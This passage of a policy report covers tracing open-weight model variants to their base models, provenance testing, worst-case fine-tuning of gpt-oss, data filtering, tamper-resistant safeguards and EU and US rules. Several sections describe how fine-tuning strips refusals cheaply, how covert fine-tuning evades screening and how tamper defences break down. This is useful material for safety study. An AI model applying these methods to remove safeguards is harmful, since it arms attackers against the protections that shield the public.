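| base → translator → mathematics model | 0.1 − 0.4 = −0.3 |

Ogawa and colleagues built 25 family trees, each with seven or nine models, from Llama and Qwen bases. A method that used examples from the models' actual training data identified 74 percent of parents correctly. A simpler version, which compared lists of the tasks each model seemed to have learned, identified 84 percent. A method based on how often models predicted the same next token identified 62 percent, and guessing that every model came directly from the base was correct for 32 percent.

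With new examples of the same tasks, the main version fell to 56 percent, the simpler one to 50 and the method based on matching predictions to 51. Results varied so much between trees that the main version's five-point lead over matching predictions is only weak evidence that it works better. TRACE seems to detect how well a model fits particular training examples more than what skills it has learned.

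TRACE also assumes that the list of models is complete. If the mathematics model were missing from the example, TRACE could only attach the translator to the base and report the translator's grandparent as its parent. This would happen often, since people delete models and companies keep intermediate versions private. The method also requires a list of every fine-tuning task and leaves out merges. In the main tests, it was given the identity of the base. When it had to identify the base itself, it was correct in 22 of 25 trees with training examples and 15 of 25 with new examples.

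Distances between weights recovered every link in the same trees, but not the links' directions. Every link must point away from the base model, so someone who has the weights and knows which model is the base has little need for TRACE. TRACE is more useful for models available only through an online service that returns log-likelihoods.

### Testing a disputed parent

The Model Atlas and TRACE are meant to map many models at once. *Attesting Model Lineage by Consisted Knowledge Evolution with Fine-Tuning Trajectory* (Shang, Li and colleagues, 2026) instead tests a single disputed parent-child pair. It covers two kinds of deception. Someone may take a model, alter it and deny its origin, or may falsely claim to have made the parent of a successful model, perhaps by presenting its grandparent as the parent.

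Their test constructs a third model from the weights of the other two:

θ_Δ = θ₀ + θ_P − θ_C

θ_P and θ_C are the weights of the claimed parent and child, and θ₀ is the parent's weights before its own training began. The third model represents what fine-tuning changed. The test gives all three models the same inputs and turns their responses into lists of numbers. If the claim is true, the child's list plus the third model's list should roughly equal the parent's.

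Shang and colleagues report reliable results for language models, image generators and classifiers. But their theorem makes this match necessary for descent, not sufficient, so a clear mismatch counts against a claim of descent, while a match is only supporting evidence. The test also needs the weights of both models and the parent's starting weights, which an outsider rarely has. Shang and colleagues expect an owner to begin by comparing the models' answers, then ask a court for access to the suspected copy's weights.

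### Tests that need only answers

Nikolić, Baluta and Saxena (2025) developed a test for that first stage in *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models*. It sends the suspect model and its candidate parent short random prompts whose continuation is hard to guess, and counts how often the two models produce the same first token. It also compares the suspect with a set of control models to estimate how often unrelated models agree by coincidence. The test reports descent only if the suspect agrees with the candidate parent significantly more often than with every control.

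Suppose the suspect model matches the candidate base model on 35 percent of prompts and the closest control model on 30 percent. With 300 prompts, chance alone would produce a lead this large about one time in ten, but with 3,000 it would do so less than once in 10,000.

Nikolić and colleagues tried the test on more than 600 models with up to 4 billion parameters. With 3,000 prompts, it found 80 to 90 percent of the relationships that existed, and 90 to 95 percent of those it reported were real. Choosing more informative prompts reduced the number needed to about 500. If an investigator already suspected a particular parent, almost every reported match was correct.

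On the benchmark of smaller models, increasing the number of prompts from 500 to 2,000 raised the share of real relationships the test found from 56 to 77 percent, but lowered the share of its reports that were correct from 95 to 92 percent. With enough prompts, the test also detects resemblances that have other causes, such as similar training data, so a tiny p-value shows that two models are unusually alike but not that one descends from the other.

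The choice of controls matters for the same reason. A medical model will seem suspiciously close to another medical model if every control is a general chatbot. With only four random controls, 55 percent of reports were correct on one benchmark and less than 10 percent on the other.

Such a test becomes less reliable the more later changes alter the model's answers. Ordinary fine-tuning usually leaves enough resemblance to identify the true parent, which was the most similar model in 93 and 89 percent of cases on the two benchmarks. Heavy further training can erase that resemblance, so Composer 2 could be hard to trace. A quantized copy should be easy to match unless the rounding is very coarse. A merge is harder to match because the version of the test that searches among several candidates requires one to be clearly the most similar. If a merge resembles both parents equally, the test may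 report neither, though it could still identify a base they share.

Deliberate evasion is a bigger problem. Nikolić and colleagues assume that the variant's maker isn't trying to defeat the test, for example by adding noise to the answers. *Stemma* (2026) relies on fingerprints, which are prompts chosen to produce recognisable answers from one model and its relatives. The method uses the source model's full probabilities to choose the prompts but needs only text from the suspect model. It also assumes that the owner of the suspect service doesn't filter or alter the replies and doesn't know which prompts will be used, though the owner may know how the method works.

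### Evidence from the order of the training data

*Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference* (2025) offers a way to rule out similar training data as the explanation. Models tend to memorise text from late in training better than text from early on. A developer that shuffled its training data at random can therefore check whether a suspected variant assigns higher probabilities to examples that came later in that order. An independently trained model should not show this pattern, even if it was trained on exactly the same documents.

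The test covered more than 40 fine-tunes of Pythia and OLMo models with 1 to 12 billion parameters. For all but six, the chance of such a strong pattern in an independent model was at most about one in 100 million. This is much stronger evidence than similar answers, but only a developer that recorded its training order can produce it.

Even so, the result shows only that the suspect depends in some way on the developer's training run. It does not identify the direct parent or strictly prove that the suspect inherited any weights. The work also describes a version of the test that uses text alone, so a model's writing can carry some trace of the order. A student trained on enough of that text might conceivably pick up the trace too.

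### Why distillation is harder to detect

A student model may share no weights with its teacher. If their designs differ, one set of weights can't be meaningfully subtracted from the other, and even if the designs match, the distance between their weights may be large. An investigator could use Alpaca's weights to trace it to LLaMA, but would learn nothing from them about its teacher, text-davinci-003. Horwitz and colleagues describe recovering distillation links as a largely unexplored problem.

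Similar answers are ambiguous evidence because the student may have learned from the suspected teacher, from another student of that teacher, or from a public dataset that someone else collected. For example, models trained on public traces from DeepSeek-R1 could resemble R1 even if their developers never queried it. Filters like those used for Olmo 3 also remove obvious signs of the teacher.

Hidden traits are also an unreliable marker, because subliminal learning is much weaker when the teacher and student have different base models. The teacher's owner has a better chance of identifying a student if it prepares in advance, for instance by watermarking the teacher's text with a statistical pattern that it can later look for. A watermark can survive in the student only if enough of the original wording reaches the training data. The owner's records of who requested unusually large numbers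 of answers may also help.

### Finding a flaw and proving a breach

Someone who discovers a security flaw in a base model wants to find as many affected variants as possible. False alarms matter less, because each suspected variant can be tested for the flaw directly. Ogawa and colleagues cite evidence that jailbreak prompts designed for a pretrained model work better on its fine-tuned variants than prompts designed for unrelated models do, so knowing a model's descent helps in deciding which models to test.

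Suppose an investigator searches a million models, of which 10,000 descend from the flawed base model. A test that catches 85 percent of descendants and wrongly flags 1 percent of the others will return 8,500 descendants and 9,900 unrelated models. This helps greatly with the search, since the investigator has only 18,400 models left to check, but accusing the developer of every flagged model of breaking a licence would be wrong more than half the time.

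The investigator can also ignore at first which model descends from which. If two models are close and one has the flaw, the other is worth testing whether it is a parent, a child or a sibling. Incomplete tags are useful too, since each correct one makes it very easy to find another model to test.

In a licence dispute, the owner has to show that the suspect model came from its own, not the other way round, and that the resemblance has no innocent explanation, such as a common ancestor. Training records, dated copies of the weights and a comparison with the suspect model's weights would together make a much stronger case than matching answers alone. The owner must also show that its terms applied to the suspect model's maker and that the maker broke them. Moonshot confirmed that Cursor's Composer 2 came from Kimi and that Cursor had permission to use it.

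## Who can control the variants, and at what point

Other people may already have copied a variant by the time someone traces it to its base model. A common argument holds that control ends even earlier, when the developer releases the weights, because anyone can copy them and fine-tune them cheaply, further training can remove the safeguards, and there are too many makers to supervise. In *Beyond the Binary*, Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025) stress that nobody can recall a released model and that users can bypass its safeguards by fine-tuning it.

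A developer can disable a closed model after release, but it cannot disable copies of open weights that others have downloaded. *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026) recounts that on 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department told Anthropic it needed a licence to export Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5 to any foreign person, even one inside the United States. Anthropic could not check every user's nationality in real time, so it disabled both models worldwide.

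The cost of fine-tuning depends on its purpose. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) notes that removing safeguards may take minutes and cost tens of dollars. Giving a model a dangerous ability it lacks can cost far more and may not work.

Many people and organizations make variants, but most of them depend on a few base developers, and most downloads go to a small share of models. Controlling which variants exist is therefore different from controlling which ones people widely use. A criminal may need only one private variant, and the only sure way to prevent that is to act before the base model is released. A chatbot that gives bad medical advice does most of its harm by reaching many people, so the websites and companies that distribute it can still greatly reduce that harm.

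### Testing a fine-tuned worst case

Before releasing the weights of gpt-oss in 2025, OpenAI tried to find out how dangerous a variant of it could be. Developers usually test whether a model refuses harmful requests before releasing it, but an attacker can change the released model. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues therefore fine-tuned gpt-oss to be as capable as possible in biology and cybersecurity (*Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, 2025).

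The researchers imagined an attacker with strong technical skills, suitable data and a computing budget of at least a million dollars, but without the means to build a comparable model from scratch. They first used reinforcement learning to reward compliance with unsafe requests, which cut the refusal rate to almost zero while performance on general tests held up. They then trained one variant on biology tasks with a web browser and another on 264 hacking exercises.

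OpenAI compared the results with o3, a closed model that it had judged to be below its "High" risk level. In biology, a model reaches that level if it gives novices meaningful help in creating known threats. The biology variant scored below o3 on every internal test except one, where it scored one point higher. It was worse than human experts at finding mistakes in laboratory procedures. In tests by the non-profit SecureBio, it did about as well as o3 on average and 3 to 5 points better than DeepSeek-R1 with browsing.

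The cybersecurity variant hardly improved. Its gain on professional-level exercises was within the margin of error, and no model, including o3, completed any of the simulated network attacks without hints. Many failures came from poor time management or clumsy use of tools. OpenAI had already trained gpt-oss extensively in such general skills, so a short specialised run could improve them only slightly.

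According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), the company's Safety Advisory Group concluded that the fine-tuned versions did not reach the High level in either field. This is fairly strong evidence about what a well-funded attacker could have done with gpt-oss at the time. But Wallace and colleagues had limited data and simple tools, and did not try to restore knowledge by further pretraining on the documents OpenAI had filtered out. They also compared the fine-tuned versions with unmodified rival open models, which probably exaggerates how much gpt-oss added to existing risks.

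Such results can become outdated because new training methods also work on old weights. They also reveal little about newer models. In July 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute estimated that leading open models were only four to seven months behind the best closed ones in cyber capabilities (Hedlin 2026, *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety*). Each strong new base model therefore needs its own worst-case test. According to *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, gpt-oss appears to be the only leading open model whose developer has reported such a test before release.

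### Leaving dangerous knowledge out of the base

A developer can also remove dangerous material from the pretraining data, so that the model learns less dangerous knowledge that fine-tuning could bring out. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) tested this by training several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch, some on ordinary data and others on data without most of the biology text that could help someone make a weapon.

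The filter flagged every document that contained at least two technical terms from a list. The strictest version deleted all flagged documents, about 8 percent of the pretraining data. A less strict version used a small classifier to keep harmless flagged documents in the last phase of training. Filtering took less than 1 percent of the computing power used for training.

O'Brien and colleagues then gave the models multiple-choice questions on related but less dangerous biology. Always choosing the longest of the four answers would score 46 percent on the original test, so they removed questions that other models could answer from the options alone. They also used a format in which the models never saw the options together. The filtered models did no better than chance in that format, and their scores in other subjects hardly changed.

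The filtered models also resisted 10,000 steps of adversarial fine-tuning on about 300 million tokens of relevant scientific text. Earlier safeguards typically failed within a few hundred steps. Even harmless training on Wikipedia text quickly undid circuit breaking, a safeguard that disrupts a model's internal activity on harmful subjects. The same training did not restore the filtered models' missing knowledge.

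The attack took about 17 hours on two processors, which would cost roughly $70 at $2 per processor-hour. Someone with a million dollars could pay for nearly 15,000 such runs. The experiment is therefore good evidence that filtering withstands a cheap attack, but weak evidence that it would withstand the attacker Wallace and colleagues imagined.

Filtering also failed when the prompt contained the missing information, because the filtered models could make good use of a passage that included the answer. Circuit breaking made it harder for them to use the passage, but no combination of defences withstood both fine-tuning and supplied text together. O'Brien and colleagues point out that if the information is easy to find, a person could also use it without the model. This weakness matters more when a model can combine or apply information that a novice would not understand.

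OpenAI had less success with a milder approach. It filtered gpt-oss's pretraining data for hazardous material and roughly halved the amount of text from several biology datasets. But gpt-oss did about as well on biology tests as o4-mini, a closed model of similar general ability trained without this cut in biology data. This may be because half of a large collection still contains most of the important facts. Larger models may also be able to work out more of what is missing, which would limit how far the results from 6.9-billion-parameter models apply to them.

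Data filtering probably works better for specialised knowledge than for behaviour, because a variant can learn to flatter or insult people from a small number of new examples, whatever data its base was trained on. Filtering the data for one base has no effect on variants of another, so an attacker can choose a base trained on unfiltered data.

### Safeguards that resist further training

Some researchers try to make a finished model hard to retrain. One method simulates an attack during training by fine-tuning a copy of the model to behave harmfully, measuring how well this worked, and changing the original weights so that the same attack works less well. Another method tries to remove useful information about harmful subjects from the model's internal activity.

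Several of these defences later turned out to be fragile. *A Few Steps Further* (2026) describes how researchers re-tested two of them, TAR and RepNoise, and overturned the original conclusions by changing details of the attack such as the random seed, prompt format or training data. The paper extends such tests to six defences and finds that the defences weaken as training continues.

The attacker has the advantage because the developer must finalize the weights first, and the attacker can then choose how long to train. A safeguard that survives 100 training steps offers little protection if the attacker can run 1,000. Earlier papers used different attacks and measures, so their results are hard to compare. *TamperBench* (2026) addresses this by testing 21 open models under the same nine kinds of tampering.

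Even an imperfect defence could deter hobbyists if it raised the cost of removing refusals from $50 to $50,000. But if one person paid that and uploaded the result, everyone else could download it for free. A developer would therefore need a defence that also stops the best-funded person willing to share.

### Fine-tuning as a hosted service

A developer can keep its weights private and still let customers make variants. A customer uploads training examples, and the developer trains the variant and runs it on its own computers. The developer can screen the examples, test the variant, watch how people use it and shut it down, all without having to trace a variant after it has spread.

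Screening can fail. Betley and colleagues, who discovered emergent misalignment, produced it in GPT-4o, which outsiders can fine-tune only through a hosted service. Wallace and colleagues also cite research on covert malicious fine-tuning, in which an attacker disguises the purpose of the training data. The developer therefore needs to test the finished variant as well as the data, and can still withdraw the variant if it discovers a problem later.

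The disadvantage is that customers depend on the developer and on the government that regulates it. When Anthropic disabled its models in June, its customers had no copy to use instead. A hospital or ministry that had built its work around a hosted variant could lose access to it the same way, through no fault of its own.

### Licences, model hosts and cloud providers

Once the weights are public, a licence can still deter a company with a reputation and assets to lose. It has less effect on anonymous uploaders, and many uploaders already replace restrictive licences with permissive ones. Some developers also give up this control themselves. Alibaba released Qwen4-35B-A3B under Apache 2.0, which does not restrict uses, so it has no grounds under the licence to object if someone trains the model to stop refusing requests.

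Contracts can go further than public licences. *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025), a guide by the law firm Orrick, notes that the EU's AI Act does not require people who modify a model to inform its original developer. The guide suggests contract terms that require them to report changes, allow audits and supply documentation. These terms could work between two companies that negotiate directly, but a developer could not audit thousands of strangers who downloaded the model.

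European law also gives developers a reason not to restrict variants too much. The AI Act exempts some open models from duties such as preparing technical documentation. Under European Commission (2025) guidelines, a licence qualifies only if it lets people freely use, modify and redistribute the model. A licence does not qualify if it bans commercial use or sets special terms for companies with many users, though proportionate safety restrictions are acceptable. A developer who adds broad restrictions to control variants may lose the exemption. Models that pose systemic risk, roughly the most capable ones, do not get the exemption under any licence.

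Hosts such as Hugging Face can remove a model, require users to request access, or make it harder to find. These measures work best against widespread use. When Stable Diffusion 1.5 disappeared from Hugging Face, models derived from it remained. Under the Commission's guidelines, a developer who uploads a model to someone else's repository is its provider, so the developer, not the host, has a provider's duties.

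Hosts would also find it hard to write a rule against variants with weakened refusals. Wallace and colleagues list several "uncensored" variants of DeepSeek models. One of them, R1 1776 from the American search company Perplexity, answers questions on subjects that the Chinese government censors. A ban on uncensored models would treat that variant like one that helps people plan attacks, so a host needs to test what a model does. If a test cost $1, testing 3 million models would cost $3 million, but testing the 44,000 repositories that account for nearly all downloads would cost $44,000. Testing only those repositories could catch popular harmful variants but miss one that a small group uses privately.

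Cloud providers have some control over large models, because few people own the hardware to run them. Providers can refuse a customer or filter requests to models they host. Truth on the Market's *Open Models, Closed Minds* (2026) argues that policymakers should look more to firms that provide access to models. Small models are harder to control this way, because some people can run compressed copies at home.

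Finally, the law can hold whoever deploys a model responsible for what it does, whichever base model it came from. The EU's ban on "nudification" systems, for example, began to apply in December 2026. Mayer Brown's *EU AI Act News* (2026) explains that it covers systems that create sexual images of identifiable people without their consent, or child sexual abuse material. Companies may not market a system for creating such material or without reasonable safeguards against it, and deployers may not use a system to create it. Regulators can enforce the ban without tracing the base model, as long as they can find the company or person responsible.

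### The EU rule on modified models

The AI Act places duties on providers of general-purpose models but does not specify when someone who modifies a model becomes a provider too. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models*, issued on 18 July 2025, treat a modifier as a provider if the change significantly affects the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The Commission's indicative criterion is whether the modification used more than a third of the computing power that went into training the original model.

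Pretraining the 32-billion-parameter model from the earlier example took 6.9 × 10²⁴ operations. The threshold is a third of that, or 2.3 × 10²⁴. Fine-tuning on a billion tokens takes 1.9 × 10²⁰ operations, about 1/12,000 of the threshold. To cross it, the modifier would have to train the model on 12 trillion tokens.

| Modification | Share of original compute | Compared with the threshold |
|---|---|---|
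| billion-token fine-tune of the 32B model | 1/36,000 | 12,000 times too small |
| 300-million-token attack in *Deep Ignorance* | about 1/1,800 | about 600 times too small |
| Composer 2, by Cursor's account | about 3 times | about 9 times above it |

Cursor would therefore probably count as a provider if it offered Composer 2 in the EU. Almost all hobbyists fall far below the threshold. Someone who removes a model's refusals does too, although that change may matter more for safety than a much longer training run on ordinary text.

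If the modifier does not know how much computing power the original took and cannot estimate it, the threshold is instead a third of 10²⁵ operations for a model with systemic risk and a third of 10²³ for other general-purpose models. If the 32-billion-parameter model fell in the second group, the threshold would drop to 3.3 × 10²², or about 174 billion tokens of fine-tuning, still far more than the billion-token run used. A base developer that kept the original's computing power secret could make the rule about 70 times stricter for people who build on its model.

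The Commission based the threshold on relative compute partly to avoid discouraging people from modifying small models. It acknowledged that few modifications would reach the threshold in 2025 and that it might change its approach. A smaller change could in principle count, because the one-third figure is only an indication. Technology's Legal Edge, a law blog, describes the assessment as case by case, but a hobbyist has little reason to expect such an assessment under the guidelines.

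A modifier who becomes a provider must document only the modification, including its training data, and needs a copyright policy for that data. If the original model poses systemic risk, the new model is presumed to pose it too, and the modifier must also notify the Commission, assess the risks and reduce them.

Orrick's *Guidelines on the Scope of the Obligation for GPAI Models* (2025) explains that the original developer's later fine-tunes count as the same model, however much computing power they use. The legal status of two variants made in the same way can therefore depend on who made them. For hosted fine-tuning, the Commission says that control of the weights may help decide who made the change.

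The rule appears to be unchanged as of December 2026. Mayer Brown's summary of the Digital Omnibus, which amended the AI Act in July, lists no change to it. According to the European Commission's *Guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models* page, the guidelines are not legally binding but will guide enforcement. Since 2 August the Commission has been able to evaluate models, restrict market access and impose fines (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*).

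The Commission can also require a provider to recall a model. A recall could end the use of a hosted variant. For open weights, a recall could remove the official copy and expose companies that keep offering the model to legal action, but it could not delete files that people have already downloaded.

### US policy on open weights and distillation

The United States has no comparable rule for people who modify models. In August 2026, the White House was preparing a voluntary review of advanced models that would exempt lower-cost open ones (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026, *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models*). Later that month, it published a list of 15 technologies critical to national security, which did not include open-weight AI (Stan, 2026, *The US critical tech list has crypto, not open-weight AI*).

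Distillation is more sharply disputed. In July, a senior White House official accused Moonshot of secretly distilling Anthropic's Fable to build its open model Kimi K3 (Johnson, 2026, *White House accuses Chinese company of distilling Anthropic’s Fable*). Even if the accusation is true, Kimi K3 is not a variant of Fable, so Anthropic would have to rely on its terms of service or on government action.

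Lawfare reports that US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said sanctions were "on the table", and that the debate has extended to liability for hosting Chinese models. Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta and more than 230 other companies and organisations warned against broad restrictions. They have a practical reason to worry, because many of the large open models that American organisations released in 2026 were variants of Chinese ones, and a ban on the base models could make those variants hard to sell or support.

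*Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026) reports that, by mid-October, the US government had not put Chinese developers of open models on the Entity List, which restricts exports to named organisations, or issued a comprehensive policy on distillation. Under a bipartisan bill, NIST, the US standards agency, would develop guidance on resisting distillation (Johnson, 2026, *Bipartisan bill would develop federal guidance for distillation attacks*).

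Developers have also acted on their own. Zhou writes that Anthropic stopped users from editing earlier parts of a conversation, which makes it harder to extract Claude's reasoning. Such measures can protect a closed model's answers from copying, but they don't affect variants made from weights that are already public.

### Restraint, added risk or rules on use

The best argument for delaying the release of weights is that a developer can publish them later but can never take them back. Waiting allows time to test the model, and outsiders can use it through a hosted service in the meantime. Özcan and colleagues look for a path between open and closed models. Delay is less useful if another developer soon releases an equally capable model, which is likely in cybersecurity given the estimated gap of four to seven months.

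OpenAI based its decision on gpt-oss partly on a different standard, how much the release would add to existing risk. Withholding a model prevents little harm if an attacker can download one that is just as dangerous. But every developer can use this argument, and small increases in risk can add up. If each new open model scores 3 points higher on a test of dangerous ability than the best open model before it, the best score rises by 30 points after ten releases. Wallace and colleagues warn of this problem and recommend also judging the absolute level of risk.

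Others would regulate what people do with models. This approach suits harms such as fake sexual images or discriminatory hiring, where there is usually a company or person to hold responsible and a chance to stop the harm from spreading. It is weaker against an anonymous group planning a mass attack, because punishment afterwards would come too late. Tech Policy Press published an argument for an intermediate position, in which open models would not be banned but their developers would have to reduce foreseeable risks.

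Restricting open weights also reduces variety, which is itself valuable. An article in Just Security points out that most governments, universities and startups will never be able to build a leading model from scratch, and many cannot afford to depend entirely on expensive closed ones. They can adapt an open model to their own language and laws. Anthropic's June shutdown supports the case for local control, since no outsider could have switched off an open model running on an institution's own computers.

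Research also benefits from open models. Schreiber and Goldstein could see when misalignment appeared in open models, but could not see this in GPT-4o. O'Brien and colleagues published their filtered models so that others could attack them. Outsiders would find it harder to check claims that a safeguard works if only the original developers could modify models.

The benefits for languages and competition are less certain. People can make variants for neglected languages, but the languages listed for derived models have drifted towards English. A small company can build a specialised product without paying for pretraining, but it then depends on one of a few base developers. Dean Ball argues that open weights discourage investment in frontier models and could leave the state to provide AI, a view that Truth on the Market disputes. Developers such as Alibaba earn money from services built around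 open models, but that income may not cover the cost of every future base model.

Limiting open releases in the United States would also affect which base models the rest of the world uses. The Just Security article argues that ending them would push users towards Chinese models without slowing Chinese progress. Hedlin wants the US government to make safer open models a national priority, and the Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China’s Open AI Models* (2026) proposes a legal safe harbour for them. These proposals would improve safety only if the new models were safer than the Chinese ones and good enough that people chose them.

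Much of the benefit of variety probably comes from models well below the frontier, since small models account for most downloads. A government could therefore require worst-case tests and allow delays for the most capable base models while leaving most variants alone. The cutoff would need regular review, because Wallace and colleagues expect that even small open models could reach the High level if progress continues at a similar pace.
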